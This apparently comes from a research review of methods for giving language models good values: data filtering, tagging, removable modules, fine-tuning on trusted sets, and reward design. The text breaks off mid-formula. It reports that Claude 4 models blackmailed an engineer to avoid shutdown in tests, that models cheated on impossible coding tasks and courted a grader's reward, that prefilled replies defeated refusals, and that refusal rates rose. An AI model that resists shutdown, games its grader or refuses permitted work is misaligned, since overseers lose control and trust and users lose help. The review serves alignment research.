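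Text by a skilled norm violator contains both the skill and the bad conduct. Suppose a hacker's forum post explains clearly why a login page is insecure, then boasts about selling the card numbers stolen through it. A document filter that drops the post removes a good lesson in computer security along with the boast. A token filter for dangerous capabilities would remove the lesson and could leave the boast. Teaching a model the skill without the conduct would require a filter that removes the boast and keeps the lesson. Even that may not be enough, because the lesson may be written for readers who want to break in.

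Most of the measured results concern capabilities. They show how precisely a filter can cut, but they are only indirect evidence about values.

### Removing medicine one token at a time

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous capability. They wanted models to lack medical knowledge but keep related knowledge, especially of biology. They labelled the training tokens for their classifier using a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features that people can often interpret. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, and extended the label to adjacent tokens that activated at least one. They then trained a classifier, which takes much less compute to run, to reproduce these labels. Its error rate was 11%.

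They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered versions of a corpus of educational web pages. Their main measure is the *compute slowdown*. If a filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thousandth of the computing power, the slowdown is 1,000-fold. For the largest models, removing tokens caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, and filtering documents caused one of about 30-fold. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

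This measure somewhat favours token filtering, because the filter acts directly on the loss it uses. But the largest models were also tested on medical exams, and the filtered ones scored near chance on two of them. Their scores in subjects outside biology and medicine did not noticeably fall. The token-filtered models' answers to common health questions were at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's, and included the statement that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

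Rathi and Radford also found that, for the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did. They trained models of 521 million parameters with thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. The result makes sense because a token filter can cut a few words from a text that a document filter would have to keep or drop whole, such as an article on hydroponic farming with one sentence about foodborne illness.

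When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A lower threshold can compensate for a poor classifier. It removes nearly all of the medical text but only part of everything else, and a large enough model can still learn most other subjects from what remains. Aggressive filtering still lowered performance in every area.

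#### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

Rathi and Radford tested whether a model that has never learned medicine is hard to control when someone asks about it. They fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused held-out health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The document-filtered model generalised badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

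Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model learned to distinguish text it had been trained on from text it had not. This is enough for a developer to teach the model to refuse all medical questions. But classifiers using the filtered models' internal activity had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer might struggle to make such a model answer one kind of medical question and refuse another.

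### Results at larger scale

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) studied document filtering as a way to protect models with public weights, which anyone can retrain. According to Rathi and Radford, the study's filtered 6.9-billion-parameter model was ten times as resistant to harmful fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Filtering did not help when a user put the missing information in the prompt.

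In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters on data with virology filtered out. Larger filtered models fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size on virology, while almost matching them on other subjects. This supports the finding that filtering becomes more effective with scale. However, the larger filtered models were still better at virology than the smaller ones, and all of them were far smaller than the leading commercial models. Rathi and Radford warn that a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses, or from a web search.

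Commercial filters can be much cruder than the ones in these experiments. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data from the model's pretraining corpus, and leaves detection tailored to specific harms to future work. Stricter filters also remove more training data, and *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) points out that filtering shrinks the corpus when larger models need more text.

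In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran the best large test of how filtering affects a model's values. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. A classifier scored each document from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful), and for one model they excluded documents scoring 3 or more, which held 5.5% of the tokens, from the loss. They then fine-tuned the filtered and unfiltered models identically and used moral dilemmas to test which values each model prioritised. Both favoured learning and creativity, as did a model trained on added ethical commentary only at the end of pretraining. Models trained on this commentary from the start favoured truthfulness and justice. So filtering out a large amount of harmful text did not noticeably change the model's leading values. The shared fine-tuning could have hidden some differences, but a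 developer would fine-tune a filtered model too.

### Why toxic text can make a model easier to correct

Filtering out bad conduct may even make it harder to suppress later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, start from the idea that a language model represents concepts as directions in the space of its internal activity. There are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction of concept $i$, with length 1, its *entanglement* is its largest overlap with any other concept:

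$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|.$$

If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8, then pushing the model's activity one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units along some unrelated concept. At 0.4, the side effect is half as large.

Li, Chen and colleagues first tested this on a toy model that had to represent twelve patterns from three sources in only four dimensions. Spreading the patterns as evenly as possible could reduce their average entanglement to no less than 0.43, and in practice it was around 0.8. When one source supplied little of the training data, its patterns were more entangled than the rest, but their entanglement fell towards the average as the source's share grew. By analogy, a model that rarely sees toxic text may not form a separate concept of toxicity.

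They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with a billion parameters, on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a great deal of abusive content. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data, while the amount of clean text stayed the same. They trained two models on each mixture. The model with 25% toxic data represented toxicity more clearly, as simple classifiers could detect it from the model's internal activity slightly more accurately.

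The next step was to make the models less toxic. The table compares the model trained on clean data with the one trained on 10% toxic data. *Steering* shifts a model's internal activations away from the toxic direction as it generates text. Toxicity scores range from 0 to 100 and are based on responses to Toxigen, a set of prompts about minority groups. Text loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text.

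| Treatment | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% toxic data | Text loss, clean data | Text loss, 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respect | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference tuning | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

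The model trained on toxic data was more toxic than the clean model without treatment, but less toxic after each of the treatments. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model was with strong steering, and weak steering did much less damage to general ability. With steering, the benefit peaked at 10% toxic data.

The evidence is uneven, however. The difference after supervised fine-tuning is under two points, which is weak evidence with only two runs per mixture. In a separate test with 200 adversarial prompts, attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time against the steered model trained with toxic data and 46% of the time against the steered model trained on clean data, a gap that could be due to chance. The models were small, and toxicity here means offensive language, which is easier to recognise than fraud or deception.

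No direct replication seems to have appeared, but an experiment by Minder and colleagues offers some indirect support. They added short first-person comments on the ethics of many training documents, which made a model with 1.7 billion parameters better at following a written set of values. Most of this improvement disappeared when they kept the comments but excluded the harmful documents from the loss. The model seems to have benefited from learning the bad text together with a judgement of it.

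Rathi and Radford explain how these results can be consistent with the finding that token filtering makes refusals easier to teach. A model trained without medical text can recognise a medical question by its unfamiliar terms. Toxic remarks mostly use ordinary words, so a model trained without toxic remarks can't recognise them this way. Running a red light is more like a toxic remark, because lights, junctions and acceleration all appear in lawful driving. Deleting the violations from the car's training data would therefore not make a red light unfamiliar to it.

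### Harmful behaviour from harmless text

Even a perfect classifier would not solve the problem, because a model can combine harmless facts into harmful answers. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this using invented links between drugs and their effects. In this setting, it was always acceptable to describe a drug's effects, including heart failure, because patients need to know about side effects, but it was unacceptable to name a drug that would cause heart failure in reply to someone who wanted to cause it.

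They removed every text that went from a harmful effect to its cause, trained a small model on the rest, and taught it to refuse harmful requests. When an attacker supplied the first word or marker of the reply, the model still gave harmful answers 30.6% of the time, and this rose to 43.2% after further fine-tuning on harmless data. The model had learned that drug B causes heart failure and could use that fact in reverse. Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought both rates close to zero but cut accuracy on safe questions from 73.5% to 53.9%, because good advice and harm required largely the same knowledge in this world.

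Image generators show a similar pattern. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that models still produced unsafe images after training on data in which the safety filter flagged nothing. Fine-tuning on a small set of entirely safe images then increased the share of unsafe outputs for every model tested, so later training can weaken the effect of filtering. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small language model misaligned. Models can also pick up some traits from filtered data that has no apparent connection to them.

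### Keeping the text and labelling it

Developers can avoid discarding useful text by rewriting the objectionable parts. In *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), rewriting a corpus greatly reduced the toxicity of models trained on it, while slightly reducing the quality of their writing and barely reducing their performance on other tasks. But rewriting leaves the facts in place. In the artificial drug world, attacks succeeded 43.0% of the time when the harmful texts were rewritten as warnings, more often than when they were deleted.

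Another option is to leave the text as it is and tag it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, put a marker for "good" or "bad" before each sentence or line of code, depending on whether its score passed a threshold. The model learned to predict both kinds of text. To generate text, they gave it the "good" marker, and it continued in the matching style. They tried this with toxic language, personal information and badly formatted code.

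Tagging makes classification errors less harmful. In the example with a million documents, the filter discards 29,400 harmless documents, whereas a tagged model still learns from them, though under the wrong marker. Chen and colleagues object that tagging does not remove any capability, so an attacker may be able to draw out the harmful knowledge. Keeping the capability is an advantage for a developer who wants to preserve a violator's skill, provided that the tag reliably controls the model's conduct.

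Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain why an ordinary prompt often fails to do that. Without a tag, a model has to guess from the text so far what kind of author it is imitating. If authors are either reckless or careful, and the model gives a probability $q$ to a reckless one, its prediction is a weighted average:

$$P(\text{next token}) = q\,P_{\text{reckless}}(\text{next token}) + (1-q)\,P_{\text{careful}}(\text{next token}).$$

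Suppose reckless authors would explain how to break into an account 60% of the time and careful authors 1% of the time. If the text so far suggests a 5% chance that the author is reckless, the model gives the explanation about 4% of the time. An attacker who writes in a reckless style could raise that chance to 90%, and the model would then comply 54% of the time. If a tag fixed the author as careful, the model would comply 1% of the time, whatever the attacker wrote.

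A tag inside the text is only one token among many, so a long prompt might outweigh it. Castillo and colleagues therefore pass their tags through a separate part of the network, which the main model can read but the text cannot change. They also replace the two tags with 844 features of meaning, each marked as present or absent. Their 3-billion-parameter model responded more strongly to this control than comparable models did to prompts or steering, and it withstood adversarial prompts that defeated those methods. The features have no values built in, so designers can choose which to turn on or off after pretraining, perhaps with the help of a trusted set.

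Li, Tang and colleagues place the tag after the text instead. A safety classifier adds a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" to every passage of up to about 100 words, and a signal to stop follows each unsafe verdict. The model learns to predict the verdicts as well as the text, so it can check its own output as it writes. In the artificial drug world, this reduced the success rate of attacks to 7.6%, or 2.2% after fine-tuning, while accuracy on safe questions was 75.0%. On real text, a model with 1.7 billion parameters also resisted attacks better than one trained without verdicts. Both results depend on fine-tuning data in the same format.

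### Confining a skill to a removable module

Roland and colleagues keep all the text but control where in the network the model stores what it learns. Their method, GRAM, adds a module for each sensitive subject, made up of a small group of neurons in every layer. When the model reads virology, it uses both its general weights and the virology module, but training updates the module more often than the general weights, which it sometimes freezes completely. Deleting the module after training removes most of the model's knowledge of virology. On general text, training occasionally switches on a random module so that the model works well with or without it.

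In one experiment, a model with 800 million parameters was trained on 16 billion general tokens and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting GRAM modules removed a subject nearly as well as never training on it, and the removal held up against an attacker who fine-tuned the model on that subject. One training run produced what would have taken five runs with filtering. *LoRA adapters*, small sets of added weights trained while the original model stays fixed, performed about as well when used one at a time. Unlike the GRAM modules, they interfered with each other when several were active.

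GRAM also works better than filtering when labels are missing. Roland and colleagues tested this by removing the labels from half of the data. A filter treats unlabelled virology as general text, so the model learns it. GRAM leaves all its modules on for unlabelled text, and the virology module tends to absorb the unlabelled virology because it already predicts such text best. Deleting that module removed more knowledge than filtering did. However, they removed the labels at random, and do not yet know what happens when errors follow a pattern, such as when a classifier consistently misses politely worded fraud.

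The researchers have also not worked out how to fine-tune a GRAM model to follow instructions. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, cautions that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. Conduct is likely to be even harder to separate, because the modules divide text by subject. A module trained on fraudsters' emails would probably learn persuasive writing along with the deceit. Deleting it would remove both, and the model would keep only what its general weights had learned about persuasion from honest writers.

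## Fine-tuning a capable language model on a small trusted set

A developer can also train the model on the whole corpus, including the skilled norm violators' text, and then train it briefly on text that shows endorsed values. Most language models are already trained in this order, so the standard pipeline is a large-scale test of whether a model can learn its skill from many people and its values from a few. In the driving example, a final stage of training on the lawful driver's recordings could teach too little, so that the car stops only at junctions like the recorded ones, or too much, so that it brakes needlessly everywhere.

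### Eighty answers, then a thousand

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) ran an early version of this test on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. They picked eight categories of sensitive topics, wrote a position on each, and hired a professional writer to answer 80 questions in line with those positions. Seventy covered broad subjects such as history, science and government policy, and the other ten targeted categories in which the model had done badly at first. One of those ten was what makes a person beautiful, and the writer answered that standards of beauty differ between people, cultures and generations.

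They fine-tuned models of between 125 million and 175 billion parameters on these answers. To check whether any well-written text would have the same effect, they also fine-tuned control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. A toxicity classifier scored each model's answers to new questions. Human raters judged how well each answer matched the written positions, without knowing which model had written it. The values-trained models beat the original and control models on both measures, and the effect was greatest in the largest models. On most standard capability tests, the largest values-trained model stayed within 1% of the original's accuracy.

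Eighty examples were therefore enough to change how the model wrote about the chosen topics, with almost no loss of skill. But the test questions came from the same eight categories, and none rewarded a bad answer, so the results are little evidence of how the model would act when good values conflict with a reward. Solaiman and Dennison also looked at the words models most often used to describe groups of people. Many of the insults disappeared, but new stereotypes replaced them, such as "Tomboy" for women and "Intelligence" for Jewish people.

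*LIMA* (2023), by Chunting Zhou and colleagues, applied a similar method to the general behaviour of an assistant. They collected 1,000 prompts on varied subjects, with responses in one consistent style. They took some of these examples from question-and-answer forums and wrote the rest. Human judges considered their model's responses at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback.

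Zhou and colleagues explain such results with the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which is that a model acquires nearly all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment only shows it which of the formats it has already learned to use when it talks to people. They infer that a fairly small set of examples should be enough to tune a pretrained model.

If the hypothesis is right, a small trusted set doesn't need to teach any skill, because the model already has it. The implication for values is less clear, because a model could learn to answer in the format of a polite assistant while keeping any conduct it learned from the crowd.

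### How little a model needs to be told

The terms "knowledge", "capabilities" and "formats" are vague, so *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* replaces them with a length. Let $T$ be a task, $\delta$ a target score and $\theta$ the weights of a pretrained model. The complexity of the task, given the model, is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target with access to those weights:

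$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta) = \min_P\{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\,\}.$$

The program can contain a prompt, a LoRA adapter, or compressed training examples on which it fine-tunes the model before answering. A trusted set therefore counts towards the program's length. According to the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pretrained model is available.

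No procedure can compute the shortest program, so the researchers searched for short programs that work, whose length gives an upper limit on the complexity. Before adaptation, the pretrained models they tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, roughly the length of a short paragraph) raised the largest Olmo 3 model's score to 72.2%.

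*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* also measured what the later training stages change. After pretraining alone, SmolLM3 needed a program of about 6 gigabytes to reach its best mathematics score. After the later stages, making the program longer than about a kilobyte improved the score little. The later stages included training examples for these same tests, which may account for some of the drop in program size, but the result still suggests that these stages mostly make existing abilities easier to reach.

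Critics of the original hypothesis, including Raghavendra and colleagues and Lambert, point out that performance on many tasks keeps rising as developers add fine-tuning data. The restatement allows for this by naming a target score, since a 500-byte program may be enough to reach 72% but not 95%. This makes the hypothesis more precise but also harder to refute, because nobody has specified how short the program must be or how high the score. The forum post *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false* instead criticizes the original evidence, objecting that *LIMA* reported no benchmark tests.

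#### What the last layer can do alone

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, measured how much of alignment is superficial by restricting what training could change. A language model turns the text so far, $x_t$, into a list of internal numbers $f(x_t)$, and a final matrix $W$ turns these into a score for each possible next token. They froze everything except a correction $\Delta W$ to that matrix:

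$$\text{scores} = (W+\Delta W)\,f(x_t).$$

They then trained $\Delta W$ to reproduce the predictions of a fully aligned version of the same model. The correction can change which words the model is likely to produce, but not how it processes the text. The table gives their results for the Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. The scores for toxicity and unsafe answers range from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

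| Version of the model | Mathematics, correct | Toxicity | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 3.7% | 0.77 | 0.66 | 34% |
| Fine-tuned in the style of *LIMA* | 5.8% | 0.86 | 0.84 | 42% |
| Last layer corrected | 14.0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 66% |
| Fully aligned | 23.0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 68% |

Across two model sizes, the correction produced all of the gain in safety, but on average only 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. By this measure, alignment is only partly superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* disputes the measure, because changing only the last layer gives neither short programs nor high scores, and knowledge could be easy to reach in other ways. The mathematics that this change missed may therefore already have been in the model.

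The *LIMA* row matters more for values. Fine-tuning on a thousand good answers made the model less safe, presumably because it learned to help whoever asked. A trusted set has to include examples of the norm being applied, because competent, friendly answers don't demonstrate it.

Perfect safety from the last layer is also less reassuring than it looks. Chen, Perin and colleagues found that the aligned and unaligned models differed most in roughly the first ten tokens of a response, where a refusal usually begins. A change this shallow is easy to add or undo. They cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples broke a model's safety training. In the artificial drug world of the previous section, an attacker could get harmful answers by supplying the first word of the reply.

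### When the trusted teachers are less skilled

The people whose values a developer trusts may know less than the model. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this situation by letting a small model teach a large one. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers to a task, used it to label new questions, and fine-tuned a large model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned a copy of the large model on correct answers. The *performance gap recovered* is

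$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}},$$

where the ceiling is the score of the copy with correct answers. A student that merely imitates its teacher scores 0, and one that loses nothing to the teacher's mistakes scores 1.

OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) reports that GPT-4, when fine-tuned on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. Adding a loss that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions drew out most of GPT-4's capabilities on these tasks, bringing it close to the performance of GPT-3.5. The usual explanation is that the large model already represents the right answer, and the labels only show which of its many concepts is meant. This resembles the superficial alignment hypothesis, but with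 a less reliable teacher.

More recent results vary widely by task. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) used two small models to teach Qwen-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters. They also tested a selective method, in which a classifier predicts whether the student already knows the answer to a question. If so, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the teacher's label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions.

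| Task | Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student, plain | Student, selective | Ceiling | Gap recovered, plain | Gap recovered, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | GPT-2 | 64.7% | 77.9% | 83.3% | 93.4% | 46% | 65% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | GPT-2 | 64.9% | 65.9% | 68.6% | 89.9% | 4% | 15% |
| Everyday reasoning | GPT-2 | 67.2% | 72.0% | 75.1% | 89.7% | 21% | 35% |
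| Science questions | Qwen-1.8B | 83.8% | 88.1% | 90.6% | 93.4% | 45% | 71% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | Qwen-1.8B | 78.9% | 80.9% | 83.4% | 89.9% | 18% | 41% |
| Everyday reasoning | Qwen-1.8B | 79.1% | 81.4% | 83.9% | 89.7% | 21% | 45% |

Less skilled teachers lower the model's performance when they teach the skill itself. With plain fine-tuning and GPT-2 as the teacher, the student scored 15 points below its ceiling on science questions and 24 points below it on reading questions. Other remedies have been unreliable. Lang and colleagues found that the confidence loss left the student worse than its teacher on reading questions when the teacher was GPT-2. In a follow-up by the research group EleutherAI, only a version of this loss showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

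The loss may be smaller when the teacher judges which answer is better, a task closer to values. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters learned from 30% of a set of human preferences, then labelled the rest to train models with 7 and 14 billion. A separate scoring model rated the trained models against the same models before preference training. They averaged 53.9% with human labels, 55.8% with the small model's labels, and 56.6% when training gave more weight to the small model's confident labels. The gaps are small and the judge was another model, but the small model's labels did not visibly hurt the results.

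None of this guarantees that a student will correct its teachers' errors of conduct. If all the teachers share a blind spot, a capable student will learn it well, just as a majority vote among demonstrators would preserve it.

#### Damage from a better teacher

Training on a teacher's answers can also harm a model's skill even when the teacher knows more than the model. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (De la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) reports such harm in Qwen3-32B, an open model that other researchers had fine-tuned on about 10,000 answers by Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's larger models. The answers applied a philosophy of impermanence, meant to make the model less attached to its own survival. The paper measured skill on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The misconduct rate in the table averages results from two kinds of fictional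 scenario, which tempt the model to commit murder or to smuggle out data.

| Fine-tuning of Qwen3-32B | Science questions, correct | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | about 40–46% |
| Claude's answers, released model | 46% | 10% |
| Answers on the same philosophy by Qwen itself | 61% | 12% |
| Claude's answers mixed with Qwen's own answers to general questions | 69% | 4% |
| Claude's answers first, Qwen's general answers afterwards | 71% | 41% |

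Fine-tuning on Claude's answers reduced misconduct but lowered the model's score on science questions by about a third. This was partly because the model often failed to finish its answers. In one run, it gave a final answer to only 71% of the questions, compared with 98% before fine-tuning. The score seems to have dropped because Claude's text was unfamiliar to the model. In smaller experiments, training on answers from GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5 hurt performance, while training on answers from a larger Qwen model, which writes more like the model being trained, hurt it very little.

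Mixing in the model's own text repaired the damage, but mixing in Claude Sonnet's general answers to the same prompts did not. Most of this evidence comes from one test of skill, and a broad test of knowledge showed no clear difference between teachers. The remedy for the car would be to mix the lawful recordings with the car's own ordinary driving, so that it learns to stop at red lights without forgetting how to steer.

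In the last row of the table, harmless training *after* the values training restored the skill but erased nearly all of the improvement in conduct. In another run, such training erased up to 88% of the improvement, but only 39% in a model that had also been trained on documents about the philosophy before fine-tuning, a method called model spec midtraining. Putting the values training last helps only if no other training follows it, or if later training keeps reinforcing the values.

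### Showing good conduct and explaining it

In 2025 Anthropic tested models in fictional scenarios that tempted them to do serious wrong, and some of them, including its own Claude 4 models, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to a gap in the trusted data. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of conversations, but the scenarios gave the model tools and a task to carry out alone. They argue that in this unfamiliar setting the model fell back on what it had learned from pretraining text about AI systems, including a good deal of science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

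They first tried showing the model good conduct in similar situations. They generated scenarios that offered an AI an unethical way to reach its goal, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI didn't take it. Training Sonnet 4 on these transcripts, which totaled 30 million tokens, reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%, averaged over blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

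Next, they changed how the model explained itself by adding an instruction to think carefully, act openly and respect established rules while generating the responses. They deleted this instruction before training. The model now discussed the ethics of the choice in its responses, where before it had often just resisted the temptation. Training on these responses cut misconduct to about 3%, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens.

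In the most efficient dataset, a *user* faces a dilemma and asks the assistant for advice, and the assistant itself faces no temptation. In one example, the person in charge of cybersecurity for a power grid asks how far automatic defences should be able to act without human approval. The assistant declines to pick a number, because engineers, executives and perhaps regulators should make that decision, and then explains what they ought to consider.

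| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Right actions in scenarios close to the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Right actions with ethical reasoning, close to the test | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users on dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data matched the results of the largest set with about a twenty-eighth of the tokens. The model trained on it also generalised better, with the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a broader automated assessment. Training on scenarios close to the test can remove the misconduct that the test detects but leave similar misconduct elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

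#### Which part of the advice mattered

Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write the advice. Claude took a section of its *constitution*, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and behave, and invented a dilemma to which the section applies. It drafted the user's question, improved it, drafted an answer, and then rewrote the answer with the section in view. Skipping the improvement of the question raised misconduct to 2%, an increase within the margin of error, but skipping the final rewrite raised it to 19%, almost as high as with no advice data.

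Dilemmas alone therefore taught the model very little, and nearly all of the benefit depended on the quality of the answers. This supports the view that reasons matter but doesn't isolate their effect, because rewriting can improve an answer in many other ways. De la Fuente and Conmy tested the idea on a trivial habit, putting the final answer in a box. A model trained only on boxed answers to mathematics questions boxed 10.3% of its answers to other questions. When each example began with a first-person sentence stating that the final answer always goes in a box, the rate was 94.5%. But an irrelevant sentence about the question being one of a larger set also raised the rate, to 62.5%, which they cannot explain.

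Claude Sonnet 4 served as the demonstrator and wrote the advice, even though it was the same model that misbehaved in 22% of the tests. Its own conduct was not a trustworthy example, but it could apply a trustworthy document when given one. In this design, the designers endorse a text of principles, and the model uses its own skill to turn the text into examples. A model that writes its own training answers also avoids the unfamiliar style that caused the damage in Qwen3-32B.

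#### Documents, stories and later training

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents that read like ordinary pretraining text. Some were blog posts, podcasts or essays discussing the constitution, and others were stories about AI systems that behave well. None of the stories targeted the test scenarios. A large mixture of the two reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in a model that had received only generic conversation training.

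Documents taught the content of the constitution better than the same information in question-and-answer form. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models usually learn facts from documents, and learn mainly how to behave from conversations. Adding about 12,000 stories, many of them about ordinary difficult conversations, cut misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories explain why a character acts as it does, but Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether these explanations are necessary or whether any stories about kind AI systems would work.

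This method needs far more text than the advice does. The document collection contained over 300 million tokens, and blackmail was still falling as the collection grew. That is much less than the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, but still too much for any person to read and approve, so the designers have to trust the process that produced it.

To see whether the effect would last, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of them trained on the constitutional documents, and then trained all four with reinforcement learning. Those three kept their advantage throughout. But the reinforcement learning tasks rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encourage, so the experiment does not show what would happen under training that rewards only success. The researchers do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its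 training tasks encourage cheating.

They also found that variety helps during reinforcement learning. They took conversations in which a user makes a harmful request and added descriptions of tools that the model had no reason to use. Misconduct in the scenarios then fell faster, even though the harmful requests were the same.

### Rewarding good conduct directly

Reinforcement learning can also teach the values, using trusted criteria instead of trusted demonstrations. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI defined fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They generated realistic conversations in twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering, and gave each conversation its own list of what a good response should do. These conversations replaced 5% of a standard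 reinforcement learning mixture. They trained a comparison model on the standard mixture alone, with the same amount of computing power.

The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations of conduct, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. In another run, the 5% contained only health conversations, and the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. This is the reverse of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad conduct leads to other kinds.

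The reward made the difference here, rather than the subject matter. Seven of the ten evaluations Jagadeesh and colleagues checked improved significantly with the beneficial reward, but none did when they used the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness. Like the results with *LIMA*-style tuning and unrewritten advice, this suggests that a value spreads only when the training signal singles it out.

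The model also lost no measurable skill. It scored 76.2% on graduate-level science questions, against 71.5% for the comparison model, and 30.5% against 23.4% on a software engineering test. In reinforcement learning the model trains on text it generates itself, which may be why it avoided the loss of skill that training on text from another source can cause. It did become somewhat more cautious, with refusals rising from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations and from 13.2% to 23.9% in the evaluations of conduct. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only questions that neither model refused, the model improved on 19 of 20 evaluations.

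The model's new behavior was also harder to undo. A prompt telling it to give bad medical advice lowered its average score on health evaluations from 0.455 to 0.336, while the comparison model's score fell from 0.395 to 0.144. A prompt asking for careful advice helped both models equally, so the training had not simply made the model ignore instructions. The model also held up better under harmful fine-tuning, but that test compared it with a model that had not had any reinforcement learning, so training on the standard mixture might have had the same effect.

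### Good conduct for the sake of the grade

A model that scores well under a reward for honesty may have become honest, or it may have learned that its grader rewards honesty. The two kinds of model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the designers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart and applies it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, which aimed at capability and included no safety training.

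They made two copies of each version and fine-tuned them on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences. Putting the claims in the training text instead of a prompt made the model less likely to disbelieve them or recognise a test.

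A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the *grader gap* for a behaviour $f$ as

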